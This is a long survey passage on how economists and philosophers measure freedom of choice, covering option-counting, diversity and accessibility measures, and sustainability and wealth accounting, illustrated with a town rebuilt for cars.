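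In 1982, eight years before Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden took a different approach. They considered what reasonable people in someone's position might prefer, which may differ from what that person prefers. They called an option "significant" in a set if at least one reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else there. In their system, adding a significant option increases freedom and adding an insignificant one doesn't change it. A rotten apple next to a good one is insignificant because nobody needs to think about which to eat.

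Jones and Sugden also accepted the no-choice axiom, and proved that the three principles conflict. In Sen's example of the walk home, suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Walking is significant, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. By the no-choice axiom, {hop} ~ {walk}. Hopping is insignificant, so {walk} ~ {walk, hop}. The last two steps imply {hop} ~ {walk, hop}, which contradicts the first.

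Which principle to drop depends on why freedom matters. If choosing matters because it exercises people's judgement, as John Stuart Mill argued, the rule about significant options is the one to drop. Sugden later pointed out that a person torn between three options may have to think hard, and that adding an obviously better fourth removes the need. If freedom matters because it helps people get what they want, the fourth option is a clear gain, and the no-choice axiom must be dropped instead.

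Foster's measure, effective freedom, starts from a collection of tastes that the person might turn out to have, without giving them probabilities. Set A offers at least as much effective freedom as set B if, for every one of those tastes, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. In Foster's example, Kamala wants Bollywood films with dance scenes on some nights and with fights on others. The films w, x, y and z have progressively less dancing and more fighting. The set {w, z} contains her favourite film for each mood, so it offers more effective freedom than {x, y}, although both contain two films.

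The measure leaves some sets unranked. For instance, {w} is better on dancing nights and {z} on fighting nights, so neither offers more. To rank such sets, Foster counts the options that a set covers, meaning those for which it has something at least as good in every mood. The pair {w, z} covers all four films, so it scores 4. The pair {x, y} has nothing as good as w on a dancing night or z on a fighting night, so it covers only x and y and scores 2.

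Another approach counts only "essential" options. An option is essential in a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, compare two sets by pooling their options, finding which are essential in the pool, and counting how many of those each set contains. This rule is the same as plain counting if every option is always essential, and the same as indirect utility, which ranks sets by their best option, if every set has exactly one essential option.

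Puppe and Xu's rule can produce circular rankings. For example, a town might have a fast tram and three slow buses that each serve some of the tram's stops. Without the tram, each bus is best for somebody, but the tram makes all three redundant. Walking and cycling are always essential. The rule ranks the three buses above walking and cycling, by 3 essential options to 2, and walking and cycling above the tram, by 2 to 1. But it ranks the tram above the three buses, by 1 to 0. Puppe and Xu show that the rule is transitive only under very restrictive conditions. It also requires us to judge which removals would reduce freedom, which is a large part of what we need a measure of freedom for.

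### People whose tastes nobody knows

These measures require more information than a list of options. Much of this extra information is hard to collect for living people and impossible for people who do not exist yet.

| Measure | Information needed | Difficulty with future people |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect utility | Each person's ranking of the options | Nobody can ask them or watch them choose |
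| Flexibility, in Arrow's version | Possible tastes, their probabilities and utilities | The probabilities would be guesses |
| Reasonable preferences | What reasonable people in that position might want | Ideas of what is reasonable change |
| Effective freedom | A collection of possible tastes | A narrow collection may leave out their real tastes |
| Essential options | Which removals would reduce freedom | The answer may depend on tastes nobody knows |

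Foster shows that if an evaluator allows for every possible taste, effective freedom can rank two sets only if one contains everything in the other. In the rebuilt town, it cannot rank any resident's old and new options, since all residents have lost walking and gained a taxi, and somebody might like taxis best. Foster's way of filling the gaps does not help, because each set now covers only its own members, so the method becomes the cardinality rule again.

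Arrow's formula can also rank sets in the same order as counting does. If all strict orderings of n options are equally likely, and an option's utility is its place in the ordering, counted from the bottom, then a set of m options is worth m(n + 1)/(m + 1) on average. This value rises with m, so larger sets rank higher, but each added option is worth less than the one before. In the town example, with eight ways of getting around and petrol as the only type of car before the rebuilding, the value of drivers' sets rises from 7.2 to 7.5, while that of non-drivers' sets falls from 6.75 to 4.5. The average falls from about 7.1 to 6.6, even though the formula ranks individual sets exactly as counting does.

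This seems a fairer picture of the town than a rise from 3.7 to 3.8, but it still depends on what counts as a separate option. If the four types of car are a single option, there are five ways of getting around, and the figure for drivers falls from 4.8 to 4 instead of rising. Treating all orderings as equally likely also makes the assumed chance that someone prefers a car depend on how the list is drawn up. Some kind of car comes top in half of the orderings when the list has eight entries, but in only a fifth when it has five.

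We usually know something about what later generations will want. In Sen's example of the three good and three bad options, suppose every possible taste ranks each good option above each bad one, and nothing else about tastes is certain. Foster shows that a set with at least one good option then offers more effective freedom than any set with none. Similarly, an evaluator could assume that future people will prefer clean drinking water to contaminated water without predicting their careers or hobbies.

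Other assumptions that look just as safe may leave people out. A resident who cannot walk far, ride a bicycle or board the tram may need a taxi to get anywhere. If we assumed that every non-driver would find walking, cycling or the tram at least as good as a taxi, we would conclude that the rebuilding did not increase any non-driver's effective freedom.

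## How can a measure show that options are different, or hard to reach?

The rebuilt town gained freedom of choice by a simple count, because a diesel car counts for as much as the tram did. The count also gives full weight to a taxi that a resident can rarely afford. Diversity measures address the first problem by accounting for how different the options are from one another. The second is a problem of accessibility, which has had much less attention.

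### Sorting options into kinds

Ten years after their theorem about counting options, Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting kinds of option instead. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) explains the method. An evaluator judges each pair of options similar or dissimilar, then sorts the set into the fewest possible groups in which every pair is similar. The number of groups is the set's diversity.

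Suppose that the town's cars and taxis are all similar to one another and that every other pair of options is dissimilar. Before the rebuilding, drivers had four kinds of transport and non-drivers had three, an average of 3.7. Afterwards everyone has one kind, so the average falls to 1, although the count rose to 3.8. If taxis are treated as a different kind from cars because somebody else drives them, drivers have two kinds afterwards and the average is 1.7, which is still a steep fall.

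Pattanaik and Xu proved that only this ranking satisfies the no-choice axiom and two other conditions. Under one, adding an option to a group of similar options increases diversity if the new option is dissimilar to at least one of them, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The other condition restricts how merging sets can change the ranking.

The method's weakness is that it treats two options as either similar or not, with no degrees in between. Suppose a traveller can choose a holiday only by its temperature in degrees Celsius, and the evaluator treats temperatures up to 15 degrees apart as similar. The set {0, 30} contains two kinds of holiday. So does {0, 15, 30}, because 15 can be grouped with either of the others. If the evaluator lowers the limit to 14 degrees, {0, 15, 30} contains three kinds.

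### Range and the most different pair

In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposed comparing option sets by their range. If the options are temperatures, the range is the gap between the coldest and the warmest. Ranking sets by range can conflict with ranking them by number of options, since {14, 15, 16} has more members than {0, 30} but a much smaller range. Klemisch-Ahlert also studied rankings that resolve such conflicts. Range alone ignores the options between the extremes, so {0, 30} and {0, 15, 30} tie at 30.

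Most options cannot be placed on a scale, so *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) ranks sets of options by how different their two most dissimilar members are. An evaluator only has to judge which of two pairs is more different, not by how much. In the paper's example, walking and taking the train are the most different ways of travelling between two cities, so {walking, train} ties with {walking, cycling, car, train} and ranks above {cycling, car, train}.

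Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge that the tie is counterintuitive. They suggest breaking ties by comparing the sets' next most different pairs, and so on. The full set then ranks above {walking, train}, but a large and varied set without the most different pair still ranks below that pair alone.

### Adding up differences

In 1992, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure of diversity that uses numerical distances between options. Bossert and colleagues showed how to calculate it step by step. The evaluator finds the option closest to any other, records the distance between them, removes that option, and repeats until one option is left. The set's diversity is the sum of the recorded distances. In {0, 20, 30}, the closest options are 20 and 30, which are 10 degrees apart. The evaluator records 10 and removes 20, because it is closer than 30 to the remaining option, 0. The last two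 options, 0 and 30, are 30 degrees apart, so the total is 40.

Suppose that in the town, two types of car are 1 unit apart, a car and a taxi are 2 apart, and any other two ways of travelling are 10 apart. Drivers' diversity falls from 30 to 5 and non-drivers' from 20 to 0, so the average falls from 27 to 3.5. If every distance were 1, a set's diversity would be its number of options minus one, and the average would rise from 2.7 to 2.8, as the count does.

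Bervoets and Gravel doubt that anyone can supply such distances. Many biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but few would say they differ exactly twice as much. This objection is fair, but a conclusion may hold even when people disagree a lot about the numbers. For example, even with all its vehicles equally far apart, the rebuilt town's score would rise only if that distance exceeded about 9.6, which would make a petrol car and a diesel car almost as different as walking and the tram.

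Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe use attributes instead of distances. They give each attribute a weight, and a set's diversity is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has. Suppose the attributes of transport are exercise (weight 3), shelter from the rain (2), door-to-door travel (2) and freedom from fares and fuel costs (1). Before the rebuilding, walking and the tram together gave every resident all four attributes, for a score of 8. Cars and taxis provide only shelter and door-to-door travel, so afterwards the score for every resident's options is 4.

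The score depends heavily on which attributes are listed. Cycling adds nothing for a resident who can walk, because the list leaves out speed. A single option can also have many attributes, so someone who could only walk would score 6, more than a driver with five vehicles to choose from. That result may make sense for a conservationist deciding which species to save, but it is strange for a measure of choice.

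Biologists often measure diversity with entropy, which depends on how evenly a population divides into categories. If p is the share in each category, entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the categories. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed using entropy to define freedom. Bervoets and Gravel point out that entropy does not depend on how different the categories are. A world split equally between two species of fly has the same entropy, 1 bit, as one split equally between chimpanzees and hippopotamuses.

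Entropy calculated from trips describes only what people do, so it can also fall when nobody has lost an option. If residents make 100 trips on foot and 100 by tram, the entropy is 1 bit. If they then make 800 extra tram trips and walk as often as before, it falls to 0.47 bits, although walking is as easy as ever.

### Gustafsson's expected compromise

These measures compare the options on offer with one another. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's "expected compromise" instead compares them with everything a person might have wanted. It is the average distance between a randomly chosen possible option and the most similar option on offer. A smaller average means more freedom of choice.

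Suppose the traveller's ideal temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 degrees. If the only options are 0 and 30, the nearest one is between 0 and 15 degrees from the ideal, so the traveller has to compromise by 7.5 degrees on average. Adding an option at 15 halves the average compromise to 3.75 degrees, even though the range stays the same.

| Temperatures on offer | Number | Range | Weitzman's diversity | Expected compromise |
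|---|---|---|---|---|
| {15} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| {0, 30} | 2 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |
| {0, 15, 30} | 3 | 30 | 45 | 3.75 |
| {0, 20, 30} | 3 | 30 | 40 | 4.17 |
| {10, 20, 30} | 3 | 20 | 30 | 3.33 |

Weitzman's measure ranks {0, 20, 30} above {10, 20, 30} because its options are further apart. Gustafsson's measure, expected compromise, ranks {10, 20, 30} higher because fewer of the options a person might consider ideal are far from every option in the set. Weitzman's ranking fits Mill's view that choosing exercises people's judgement, while Gustafsson's fits the view that freedom helps people get what they want.

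The table also shows the main objection to expected compromise. A traveller who must go somewhere at 15 degrees has no choice, but scores the same as one who can choose between 0 and 30 degrees. A lone option at 0 degrees would get a different score, 15, so the measure violates the no-choice axiom. Like Arrow's formula, it also requires a probability for each possible taste. For example, a destination at 0 degrees would be of little use if nobody wanted a holiday below 10 degrees.

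### What van Hees's results rule out

It seems reasonable that a new option should add more freedom of choice the more it differs from the options already there. van Hees examined several precise versions of this idea, using different ways of measuring the distance between an option and a set, and each led to an impossibility. One version uses the distance to the nearest member of the set. It requires that adding x to a set gives at least as much freedom as adding y if and only if x is at least as far from its nearest neighbour in the set as y is from its own. Cote reports that with four or more options, this requirement conflicts with transitivity. Four evenly spaced temperatures are enough to produce the contradiction:

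- {0, 20, 30} and {10, 20, 30} share 20 and 30. The nearest shared temperature is 20 degrees from 0 but only 10 from 10, so {0, 20, 30} offers more freedom.
- {10, 20, 30} and {0, 10, 30} share 10 and 30. Both 20 and 0 are 10 degrees from the nearest shared temperature, so the sets tie.
- {0, 10, 30} and {0, 20, 30} share 0 and 30. Both 10 and 20 are 10 degrees from the nearest shared temperature, so these sets tie too.

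The two ties imply, by transitivity, that {0, 20, 30} and {10, 20, 30} offer equal freedom, which contradicts the first comparison. Some uneven spacings avoid this contradiction, but a general rule has to work for every spacing.

The requirement is based only on the distance to the nearest neighbour, so it wrongly treats adding 20 to {10, 30} as equal to adding 0. The option 20 has a close neighbour on each side, whereas 0 has only one and also extends the range. Van Hees's results therefore rule out some simple ways of making freedom depend on diversity, but they leave room for measures that give up one of the conditions.

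| Measure | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Cardinality rule | Any difference in how dissimilar pairs of options are |
| Kinds of option | Degrees of similarity |
| Range or most different pair | The idea that every distinct new option adds something |
| Weitzman's diversity | Looking only at the nearest neighbour, and doing without numerical distances |
| Attributes | The no-choice axiom, unless all options have the same total weight |
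| Entropy | The idea that additions never reduce diversity |
| Expected compromise | The no-choice axiom |

Cote's own diversity measure keeps the no-choice axiom. Cote places a bell-shaped curve over each option and measures the area under the outline of all the curves together. The bells of similar options overlap, so every new option adds something to the score, but a near-duplicate adds almost nothing. For example, if each bell falls to 37 percent of its height 10 degrees from its centre, and a single option scores 1, then {0, 30} scores 1.97 and {0, 15, 30} scores 2.42. The width of the bells is difficult to choose, because very narrow bells hardly overlap, which turns the measure into a count, and very wide bells make almost all sets tie.

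### Carter's physical measure

Ian Carter tried to measure freedom physically, to avoid judging how similar options are. According to Cote, Carter starts from Steiner's measure, the share of actions that a person is free to take, but replaces Steiner's list of actions with possible movements of the body through a grid of small, equal units of space and time. Each movement counts in proportion to the space and time that it and its foreseeable effects take up. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another cannot, clapping adds more to the first person's freedom.

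Carter counts overlapping effects only once. Being able to fire a gun with the left hand adds little freedom for someone who can already fire it with the right, since the bullet would follow the same path. Carter hoped this would also account for diversity. A shop with 21 brands of detergent offers little more freedom than one with 7, because all the brands have much the same effect.

Cote replies that similar actions need not overlap in space and time, and that very different actions can. Eating at one pizzeria is much like eating at another, but two pizzerias at opposite ends of a city share no space. A person at a computer can watch a film, play chess or mark essays, and these very different activities take up almost the same space and time. The second example is a particular problem for anyone assessing technology, because a physical measure would miss most of what software adds or removes.

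Cote also disputes Carter's claim that the measure shows how much freer one person is than another. Physical extent can be measured in units, but freedom may not rise in proportion to it, just as doubling someone's income may not double their welfare. A lorry driver affects far more space than someone who writes a letter to a newspaper, but few people would conclude that being able to drive the lorry contributes more to freedom.

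### Options that are hard to take

Carter allows for uncertainty by discounting each option by the chance that someone will prevent it. Cote objects that this can miss interference that happens only when a person tries to act. Suppose an enemy reads your mind and blocks whatever you intend to do. The enemy leaves most of your options alone on any given day, so any particular one is unlikely to be blocked, but you would fail at anything you tried. The relevant probability is therefore the chance of success given that you intend to take the option.

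Cote gives each option a grade from 0 to 1 equal to this probability, and adds up the grades instead of counting options. In the main example, Willy and Regina can each spend the evening on job applications, logic problems or essays, or go out drinking. Both have decided to work. Regina reliably does what she has decided, but Willy usually gives in to temptation. Each has four options by a simple count. If all of Regina's options have grade 1, while Willy's three kinds of work have grade 0.3 and drinking has grade 1, then Regina scores 4 and Willy scores 1.9.

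If Willy's friends leave town, he loses an option, but his score may rise. If the grade of each kind of work rose to 0.9, he would score 2.7. Cote similarly argues that a scheme called Save More Tomorrow increases freedom because it makes saving easier without making spending harder. The scheme asks employees to commit part of a future pay rise to their pension. At the first company to try it, the savings rate rose from 3.5 to 11.6 percent.

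Some philosophers would reply that Willy is as free as Regina, since nobody is stopping him from working. Cote points out that other people can cause weakness of will, for instance by waving cocaine in front of a recovering addict. A company that designed a product to be hard to stop using would be a less extreme case.

The method works for outside obstacles too. A person locked in a room with a combination padlock can get out in principle, but has little chance of guessing the code. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on Côté's argument, suggests applying the method to inequalities of money, since a poorer person may have to work much longer to reach the same options. It also notes that adding up grades can rank a person with no choice above a person with several options, since one fully accessible option scores 1 while three options of grade 0.3 score only 0.9. An evaluator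 should therefore report the separate grades as well as the total.

A measure can combine diversity and accessibility. Cote suggests giving each kind of option the grade of its most accessible member. Suppose that in the town, walking and driving have grade 1, the tram 0.9 and cycling 0.7, and that non-drivers who want a taxi manage to get and pay for one 60 percent of the time. The rebuilding then lowers the average score from 3.3 to 0.88. Afterwards, drivers score 1 and non-drivers score 0.6, a gap that did not appear when the measure only counted kinds of transport, because everyone had one. To find the real figure for taxis, the council would have to ask non-drivers about trips they had wanted to make but could not.

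### Options that depend on someone's goodwill

Now suppose the town has only one taxi firm, and its owner may refuse any customer for any reason. The owner happens to be kind and has never refused anyone. The chance of getting a taxi may be close to 1, but every non-driver can get around only as long as the owner allows it.

Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, think this kind of dependence makes people less free even if the powerful person never interferes. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may be as likely as a free person to succeed in any given plan, so a measure that used only probabilities would treat the two alike, even though the slave's master could change his mind at any moment.

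Cote's second kind of grade measures how robustly an option is available. The evaluator considers possible worlds that differ from the actual one by varying amounts and finds the closest one in which the option is unavailable. The grade is the distance to that world divided by the greatest distance the evaluator considers relevant. An option that is already unavailable scores 0, and one that would remain available under every relevant change scores 1.

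Nobody can measure such distances precisely, but an evaluator could estimate them by counting the independent decisions that would have to change to remove an option. If three such decisions are enough for full robustness, a taxi service that one owner can withdraw scores 1/3. With three competing firms, all three would have to refuse a customer, so the score is 1. If the firms all take bookings through one dispatch company that can block a customer, the score is 1/3 again, even though a list of suppliers would still include three firms.

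There are two reasons to give less weight to an option that depends on one supplier's goodwill. First, the supplier's record may be a poor guide to the future, since the owner could sell the firm next month. Second, residents who need the owner's favour may hesitate to complain about fares or support a rival, even if the owner never threatens anyone.

Carter could account for the second reason by looking at combinations of actions. If the owner would punish complaints, residents cannot both complain and keep using taxis, so fewer combinations are open to them. Carter and Pettit would still disagree about an owner who would never punish anyone, because Pettit would see a loss of freedom in that case and Carter would not. This disagreement matters less for decisions about technology than it may seem, because an evaluator can seldom know that a supplier will stay kind for decades.

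Carter and Ronen Shnayderman raise a different objection to measuring an option's robustness by the nearest possible world in which it disappears. There is always a nearby, if unlikely, world in which the person suddenly dies and loses every option, so all options would count as equally fragile. Cote replies that the evaluator could consider only losses that other people can impose arbitrarily, or could measure how wide a range of changes the option would survive. But people may also disagree about which possible worlds are closest to ours, and then some option sets will have no clear ranking.

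Conversely, an option might be robust, because it is hard for anyone to withdraw, but improbable, because a particular person would find it hard to take. Willy's essay is an example. Cote concludes that neither grade can replace the other.

### Measuring diversity and value together

Measuring how varied and secure options are doesn't establish whether they are any good. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, propose measuring diversity and value together. In their example, one commuter can walk to work in ten ways, while another has one way of walking and one of cycling. The second commuter has fewer options but more diversity. Yet diversity isn't enough either, because a person could have many varied options that were all worse than someone else's few.

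Fayard and colleagues describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of welfare, such as mobility and nourishment. They disregard any option that another equals or beats on every dimension, so being able to hop to work adds nothing for someone who can walk. Each remaining option contributes according to how much the person values it, adjusted for how much they care about having alternatives.

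The adjustment can favour the best options or spread the weight more evenly. Suppose a person values one option at 4 and another at 2. Squaring the values gives 16 and 4, so the better option counts four times as much. Taking square roots gives 2 and about 1.4, so it counts only about 1.4 times as much. The method can therefore range from judging a set only by its best option to valuing the availability of many good ones. Fayard and colleagues also want a score that rises whenever a person gains a relevant option. They say earlier measures of this kind, by Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu, did not guarantee this.

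The choice of dimensions can determine which options are counted. If the only dimensions were speed and exercise, and cycling scored higher on both, walking would not count, even for a resident who likes to talk to a neighbour on the way to work. A measure that combines diversity and value also does not show which of them has changed. A town's score could rise because its trams had become more comfortable or because it had built a cycle path, and a council that wanted to know which would have to look at diversity and value separately.

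## Would measuring welfare or resources do instead?

A council scoring its town for diversity and accessibility would have to decide how different a taxi is from a tram and find out how often residents fail to get one. Governments already publish figures for income, wealth and life satisfaction. If one of these rose and fell with people's options, the council could use it instead. Economists and philosophers have debated whether such a substitute would work, most thoroughly for later generations.

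The usual starting point is the Brundtland Report, which a United Nations commission published in 1987. *Climate change mitigation, sustainability and non-substitutability* (Hormio, 2017) quotes the report's definition of sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Preserving that "ability" could mean ensuring that later generations are as satisfied as people are now, inherit enough assets to satisfy themselves, or have a wide range of ways to live. The commission leaned towards the last of these when it asked people to close off as few future options as possible.

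### Welfare that never falls

The economist Eric Neumayer defines sustainability in terms of welfare. Development is sustainable if it preserves forever the capacity to give each person at least as much utility as people had before. Hormio objects that this rule treats bad luck as injustice. If 25 years of freak weather brought record harvests everywhere, the next generation would be worse off once the weather returned to normal, but nobody would have wronged it. A defender of the rule could say that the lucky generation should have saved part of its surplus, but it is hard to see why that generation would have to if people in both generations live well.

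A planner who compares policies by their effect on welfare also has to add up gains and losses from different years. Economists do this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost or benefit counts for less with each year of delay. As Hormio explains, the 2006 Stern Review on climate change used a rate of 1.4 percent and recommended immediate action on emissions, while the economist William Nordhaus used about 5.5 percent and recommended only mild cuts at first. Damage of $1 million in a hundred years counts as about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

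*Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* (Page 1982) gives a more basic reason not to promise anyone welfare. People can control much of what they hand on, but they can't make their successors happy or hard-working. If a generation inherits good soil, schools and energy supplies but makes itself miserable by quarrelling, its ancestors have not failed it.

### Solow's general capacity and Hartwick's rule

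The growth economist Solow (1992), in *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, asks people to pass on a general capacity to produce economic well-being. A generation may use up oil or copper as long as it leaves enough machines, knowledge and skills for the next one to live at least as well. Solow makes exceptions for a few irreplaceable things, such as Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial, but thinks people value most natural resources for what they do. The approach assumes that producers can keep replacing scarce resources with other inputs, even at rising cost. Otherwise, Solow says, the economy would eventually stop, like a watch that can be wound only once.

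Solow describes a sustainable path as one that gives every generation "the option of being as well off as its predecessors". A generation meets this standard whether it has one way to live that well or twenty. Like indirect utility, the capacity Solow describes therefore depends only on the best option available.

The economist John Hartwick argued in 1977 that a generation should invest all the rent from exhaustible resources in other capital, such as machines, to make up for what it uses. The rent on a tonne of ore is its price minus the cost of extracting one more tonne. Solow concludes that mining is acceptable but that consuming the rents is the "cardinal sin".

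Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002), in *The Hartwick Rule*, set out why following the rule keeps welfare constant. In a simple version with one consumption good, let c be consumption, p its price and I the value of all net investment, with used-up resources entering as negative investment. All prices are present values. If population and technology are constant, and people and firms respond to prices that reflect true scarcity, then at every moment:

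p × (rate of change of c) = −(rate of change of I)

Consumption can rise only while the value of net investment falls. Hartwick's rule holds that value at zero, so consumption doesn't change either.

Welfare stays constant forever only if the economy follows the rule forever. Asheim and colleagues show that a country can invest exactly its rents for a few years and still be consuming more than it could sustain. Negative net investment doesn't prove overconsumption either, because the prices used to value today's investment depend on what the economy does later.

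In *Capital Accumulation and Resource Depletion*, Hamilton, Ruta and Tajibaeva calculated how wealthy 70 countries would be if they had followed the rule for 30 years. They found that many resource-rich countries would still have gained. Nigeria would be five times as well off, and Gabon, Venezuela and Trinidad and Tobago would be as wealthy as South Korea. They assumed that these countries could have found enough good projects to invest in.

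Economists call Solow's position weak sustainability, because it lets people replace natural assets with manufactured ones as long as the total does not fall. Strong sustainability requires people to preserve at least some natural assets as such. Randall (2020), in *On Intergenerational Commitment, Weak Sustainability, and Safety*, sees practical appeal in a compromise called "WS-plus", under which each generation passes on at least as much total wealth as it inherited, including adequate stocks of a few critical natural resources.

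### Calculating a country's saving and wealth

Anyone who accepts weak sustainability needs to know whether the total is falling. One measure is adjusted saving, also called genuine saving, which is the value of everything a country adds to its assets in a year minus the value of everything it uses up. Suppose a country saves $1,000 million, while its machines and buildings lose $500 million of their value. It also spends $200 million on education, which builds skills, and does $100 million of lasting damage through pollution. Its mines sell 10 million tonnes of ore at $100 a tonne. Extracting one more tonne would cost $60, so the rent is $40 a tonne and depletion comes to $400 million. In millions of dollars, adjusted saving is:

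1,000 − 500 + 200 − 100 − 400 = 200

The result depends on how depletion is calculated. If the average tonne cost only $40 to extract, a statistician who deducted the mines' whole margin of $60 a tonne would put depletion at $600 million and adjusted saving at zero. Solow warns against this shortcut. Wealth per head can also fall while saving is positive. If the country began the year with assets worth $20 billion and its population grew by 2 percent, its wealth per head fell by about 1 percent.

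Other statisticians add up the assets themselves. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* totals manufactured, human and natural capital. The latest edition of the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) covers 151 countries and also includes net foreign assets.

| Worldwide, per head | Change, 1995–2020 |
|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | about +50% |
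| Total wealth | +21% |
| Produced capital | +47% |
| Human capital | +9% |
| Renewable natural capital | down more than 20% |

Wealth per head fell or barely changed in 27 countries, most of them poor. According to the report, GDP per head rose while wealth per head fell in 15 percent of countries, though the World Bank's web summary gives the share as more than 25 percent.

The World Bank reasons that if wealth per head does not fall, later generations will have at least the same opportunities as people today. By opportunities it means how much people will be able to produce and consume, not how many alternatives they will have. Human capital makes up 60 percent of total wealth, and the Bank values it by workers' future earnings. A worker who could earn $40,000 in any of five occupations therefore adds as much to measured wealth as one who could earn it in only one. If software eliminated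 four of the five occupations and left pay in the fifth unchanged, measured wealth would stay the same.

The accounts also leave out the atmosphere and the high seas. The Bank acknowledges that its method assumes all assets can readily replace one another, which it thinks is unlikely to be true while people are overusing natural resources.

### Opportunity as the thing owed

Page compares the present generation to someone who borrows a friend's house for a month. Before leaving, the guest restocks the fridge, mows the lawn and puts things back much as they were. The guest could leave money instead, which might even give the friend more choice, since the friend may not want the lawn mown. Page still prefers restoring the house, because the house was never the guest's to run down. People alive now did nothing to create the oil, the soil or Shakespeare's plays, so they have a weaker claim to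 use these up than to use up what they made themselves.

Page limits the duty to essentials such as health, water and energy, and lets people substitute within a sector. Keeping the cost of extraction roughly constant in each major sector would be enough to meet the duty, though Page admits this test may be too strict. Under it, a country could exhaust its coal if other energy remained as cheap to obtain.

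Compensation also works only if somebody sets it aside. A government that floods farmland to build a dam can pay the farmers later out of the proceeds, but a generation that leaves radioactive waste behind has to set the money aside at the start so that it can grow. Money will not always grow as fast as a discount rate implies. If a country invested 1 percent of one year's output at 10 percent for a century, the fund would end up about seven times as large as the annual output of an economy that had grown by 3 percent a year. Page argues that investing on such a scale is not a real option, so harming people cannot be justified by saying that they could have been compensated.

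Even the prices in Solow's calculation depend on what people have already decided to leave to later generations. *Sustainability as Intergenerational Equity* (Norgaard 1991) presents models by the economist Richard Howarth in which older and younger generations overlap. Each way of dividing assets between the generations leads to a different efficient economy, with its own prices, interest rate and use of resources. An economy can therefore be efficient and still leave later people poor. Norgaard concludes that a society must first decide how much to transfer to later generations, and can then use economics to find the cheapest way to do it. This is a serious problem for calculating the debt to the future from market data, although Solow admits that finding the right prices involves guesswork.

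The political philosopher Brian Barry thought people owe their successors a range of choices. According to Hormio, he wanted each generation to sustain the conditions for many different ideas of a good life, instead of passing on a fixed amount of utility. He accepted that every generation must use up some resources but can make up for this by creating other productive opportunities. But he denied that benefits cancel out every kind of harm. For example, someone who pays to make a dangerous road junction safer, saving two lives a year, may not then shoot one motorist a year.

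Natural assets matter to this argument because converting them usually narrows their possible uses. A forest can be kept or turned into timber, farmland or a reservoir, but most of those options are gone once it becomes a car park. Hormio warns that a generation which converts too much could lock its successors into a way of life it chose for them. The danger is greatest for assets without substitutes, because no later investment can replace them. Economists have a separate concept, quasi-option value, for what people gain by waiting to learn more before converting an asset. The philosopher Bryan Norton used the opportunities and constraints that later people face as a criterion of sustainability.

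Hormio's case for preserving natural assets combines two claims that should be kept separate. People need a stable climate and clean drinking water to have any options at all, whereas a wild plant that might one day yield a medicine would only add to an already wide range. The economist Wilfred Beckerman thought it morally repugnant to spend vast resources on saving every species of beetle while much of the world lives in acute poverty. His objection is a good reason not to protect the plant regardless of what it costs, but it does not apply to clean water. People should sometimes even close an option on purpose, as Hormio would by eradicating malaria for ever if we could.

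### The capability approach

Amartya Sen's capability approach is a middle position between measuring welfare and measuring resources. Sen calls the things people do and are "functionings", such as being well nourished or getting around. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to them. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the one who is fasting could have eaten more. A capability set is an option set that describes each option by what it does for someone's life. A choice of four types of car adds little to it, since they all provide much the same mobility.

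Capability sets are hard to measure because most statistics record what people did. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes, combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head. It can't show whether an educated person had one career open to them or ten. Health economists have used the ICECAP questionnaires to ask people directly how far they are able to be independent, for example, or to have love and friendship. The answers still depend on what people believe is possible, so the girl who grew up thinking engineering was dull might report that she lacks nothing. Foster's effective freedom and Fayard and colleagues' score avoid this problem by starting from a list of options, which somebody has to draw up.

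In 1990, UNDP described human development as enlarging people's choices. Its 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, applies this idea to AI. UNDP argues that the effects of AI depend on the choices people make about the technology, and it judges those effects by whether they expand people's choices, meaning what they can do and be. A choice about AI can reduce the choices people have. For example, a government might pick one AI system from many and leave its citizens with a single way to apply for benefits. The Human Development Index would not register this loss as long as their health, schooling and income held up.

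### Scoring the rebuilt town

Suppose that rebuilding the town for cars added vehicles, roads and car parks worth $6 million, and destroyed a tram line and paths worth $3 million. On a ten-point scale, drivers' life satisfaction rose from 7 to 7.5 and non-drivers' fell from 7 to 6.5. A simple measure of the capability to get around is the share of intended trips that people manage to make. Before the rebuilding, this was 100 percent for everyone. It is still 100 percent for drivers, but only 60 percent for non-drivers, who can now make only the trips for which they can get and afford a taxi.

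| Average per adult | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $30,000 | $33,000 |
| Wealth | $200,000 | $230,000 |
| Life satisfaction | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Intended trips made | 100% | 88% |
| Kinds of transport, with cars and taxis as one kind | 3.7 | 1 |

The averages for income, wealth and satisfaction don't show what happened to the non-drivers, but a council could correct this by reporting the two groups separately. Suppose the council also pays for taxis until non-drivers can make every trip and are as satisfied as drivers. Welfare has risen for everyone, and nobody has lost the capability to get around. Yet nobody can walk, cycle or take a tram, so if fuel ran short they would have no other way to travel. A longer list of capabilities might include getting around by one's own effort, which everybody has lost, but the council would have to think of adding it.

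A follower of Solow could rightly reply that, in principle, correct prices would reflect the risk of a fuel shortage, so the town's true wealth rose by less than $30,000 per adult, or even fell. But to work out those prices, the council would have to know which alternatives the town had lost and what they were worth, so it would still have to assess people's options.

### When wealth buys options

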